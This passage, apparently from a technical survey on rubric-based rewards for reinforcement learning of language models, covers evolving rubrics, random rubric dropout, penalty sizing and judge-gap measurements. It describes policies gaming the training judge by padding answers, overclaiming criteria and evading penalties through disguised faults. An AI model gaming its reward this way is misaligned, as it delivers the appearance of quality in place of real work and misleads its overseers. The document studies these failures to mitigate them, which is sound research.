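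The generator is instructed to penalize active mistakes instead of missing content, and never to write positive and negative versions of the same criterion. After each update, the method deletes any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same. Of the rest, it keeps only the few whose scores have the highest standard deviation.

In one small experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (answering with the help of retrieved documents). At first, the only criterion was that the answer mention the first paper on the subject. Some answers contained Python code instead of a survey. In the run with evolving rubrics, the generator responded by adding penalties for irrelevant code, and code became less common than in a run with the fixed criterion. This is closer to direct evidence that penalties work than anything in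 the medical experiments, but it covers one prompt and an obvious fault, and positive criteria added during the same run may have contributed.

In the larger experiments, removing the evolving criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the difference grew during training. Shao and colleagues did not test the penalties separately. They found that the runs with the highest training rewards did not always do best on the benchmarks, and suggest that the policies may have learned the training judge's preferences.

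When a penalty works so well that no sampled answer has the fault, every answer gets the same verdict and the deletion rule removes the penalty. This does not change the current update, but if the fault returns, it goes unpenalized at least until the generator proposes the penalty again. The method also ranks penalties for rare faults low. If one answer in 16 has a fault, the standard deviation of the yes-or-no verdicts is 0.24, compared with 0.5 for a criterion that half the answers meet. A designer using this method should put penalties for rare, serious faults in the permanent set.

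### Hiding criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* changes which criteria count without writing new ones. At each step, it hides a random share of a prompt's criteria but always leaves at least three. It scores all 16 answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. This is meant to stop the policy from relying on a shortcut that earns credit for the same criterion at every step.

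To measure hacking, the researchers graded answers to separate test prompts every 20 steps with both the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They tracked two quantities:

- The gap between the judges is the training judge's score minus the reference judge's score on the same answers.
- The overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria that the training judge marks as met and the reference judge rejects.

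If every criterion counts equally, the gap between the judges' scores equals the overclaim fraction minus the share of criteria that only the reference judge accepts. At step 600 of the medical run without dropout, the training judge accepted 87.7% of criteria and the reference judge accepted 48.7%. The 39.0-point gap was the 41.5% of criteria that were overclaimed minus the 2.5% that only the reference judge accepted. The overclaim fraction covers all current credit, while the exploitation rate of Mahmoud and colleagues covers only newly gained credit.

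The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The late columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Test | Criteria hidden | Best reference score | Late reference score | Late gap | Late overclaim fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3% |
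| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout. The method is most useful when a designer can't run reference grading often and may train for too long.

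The medical gains are small enough to be noise. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, hiding half the criteria raised the late-training score from 23.2 to 26.2 in one run, but a repeat reached only 23.1. The science gains are larger but come from one run per setting. Both judges graded against rubrics, so the scores do not reflect padding that the rubrics don't list.

Hiding groups of similar criteria together did better than hiding them one by one, by 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science at the largest size. When criteria are hidden one by one, a near-copy of a hidden criterion can keep rewarding the same shortcut. Giving more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group disagreed lowered the late medical score to 27.0, below the run with a fixed rubric. The ranking in DR Tulu may have the same problem because it also favors criteria with the most disagreement, although the two methods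 differ in other ways.

### What dropout does to a lone penalty

The dropout experiments trained on positive weights. With true penalties, random hiding can remove the deterrent and leave the temptation.

Suppose the warfarin rubric has its five positive criteria and a single penalty of 5 points for padding. A group contains eight copies of answer A, which scores 8 points, and eight copies of an accurate but padded answer, which meets every positive criterion and scores 12 − 5 = 7 points. The judge makes no mistakes. Under the full rubric, each padded answer has an advantage of −1.

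If dropout hides three of the six criteria, the penalty is missing at half of the steps. At least one of P3, P4 and P5 remains at those steps, so the padded answer scores higher and its advantage is +1. At the other steps, its advantage is −1. Its average advantage is zero, so the penalty no longer discourages padding. If dropout hides only two criteria, the average is −0.33.

When three criteria are hidden, the padded answer still scores 0.5 points lower on average, but GRPO discards the size of that gap when it divides by the standard deviation. In real groups, other differences between answers bring the average advantage closer to what the point gap implies. The imbalance remains because padding earns points through many criteria, some of which stay visible in almost every draw, while hiding a single penalty removes the whole deduction.

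The simplest remedy is to exempt penalties and vetoes from dropout, which *Rubric Dropout* lists as an untested extension. The designer must then recheck the size of each penalty. If dropout removes half of the positive credit on average but never removes the penalty, the penalty size at which refusing becomes worthwhile is halved. For a policy that earns 5 points per attempt and incurs the penalty a quarter of the time, that limit falls from 20 points to 10. In a longer rubric, the designer could instead hide the penalty together with the criteria that the penalized fault helps to meet.

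The published formula also divides by the total weight of the remaining criteria, which penalties can make negative. If only P4, P5 and the padding penalty remain, the total is 1 + 1 − 5 = −3. The padded answer has −3 points, so its reward is −3 / −3 = +1, while A gets 0. Dividing by the remaining positive weight avoids this reversal.

### The costs of a moving rubric

New criteria can accumulate and conflict with one another. In the chemistry example from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, experts wrote 20 criteria, with 51 positive points and 35 points of penalties. The comparison with the untrained model added 13 criteria worth another 43 positive points. One gives points for a concise answer with only the necessary steps, while others give points for including reaction monitoring, purification and an alternative route. Some of the new criteria repeat expert criteria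 on hazards and alternatives, which unintentionally raises the weight of those topics.

The new criteria also weaken the penalties. The largest penalty, 10 points, falls from 20% of the positive total to 11%. If an invented procedure helps an answer meet several of the new criteria, the gain from inventing it rises while the penalty stays the same. A penalty that was large enough under the break-even rule may now be too small.

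New penalties can also lead to new evasions. A policy that loses points for Python code could switch to pseudocode or a long program outline. The generator can add a criterion for the new fault only after it appears in the sampled answers and a model detects it. Methods such as CARE, which adds vetoes during training, have the same delay. Each added criterion also has unmeasured detection and false-alarm rates.

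Changing the rubric makes scores from different steps hard to compare. If a 4-point criterion is added to the original warfarin rubric and A fails it, A's score falls from 8/12 (0.67) to 8/16 (0.50), even though the answer is the same. Deleting P1 because every answer in a group meets it would lower A's score to 3/7 (0.43), even though the advantages within the group stay the same. Training reward may therefore fall or rise only because the rubric has become stricter or easier.

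The designer can keep a frozen copy of the original rubric and use it to grade answers to a fixed set of prompts at every check. When the rubric changes, the designer should grade the same answers under both versions to separate the effect of the new rubric from the effect of training. With dropout, this requires no extra grading, because the judge grades all the criteria before the method hides some of them.

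### When to add, rewrite or remove a penalty

The evidence on how often to change a rubric is inconclusive. The rules below are based on the arithmetic of penalties and the weaknesses of these methods, and no experiment has tested them together.

The designer should **add a penalty** when a fault recurs in the policy's answers, a reference judge or a human reader confirms it, and no existing criterion covers it. Some answers to the same prompts should already avoid the fault, because a penalty that applies to every answer cancels out. Before using the penalty, the designer should test the judge on answers with and without the fault, set the penalty's size from the break-even rule, and check that it doesn't conflict with a positive criterion. The designer can also run an adversarial search like RubricArmor's at the same time to look for the next evasion.

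A penalty needs new wording when the training judge flags the fault less often but the reference judge still finds it. The new wording should cover the disguised form of the fault that the training judge misses. If the penalty fires on good answers, or on every answer in a group, it needs narrower wording. After any rewrite, detection and false alarms should be measured again, and the weight may need to change.

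The designer should remove a penalty when it duplicates another criterion, describes something that is not a fault for that prompt, or produces so many false alarms that rewording can't fix it. A penalty that is merely no longer triggered should stay, because it may be keeping the fault from coming back. If grading it costs too much, the designer can remove it for a trial period and have a reference judge look for the fault at every check.

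Rubric changes are easier to evaluate when they are made in batches at saved checkpoints than when they are made at every step. If held-out scores fall after a change, the designer can restore the earlier policy and rubric. Serious faults are an exception, because waiting for the next batch gives the policy more time to learn them. It is safer to pause the run, add the penalty or veto, and resume from a checkpoint saved before the fault spread.
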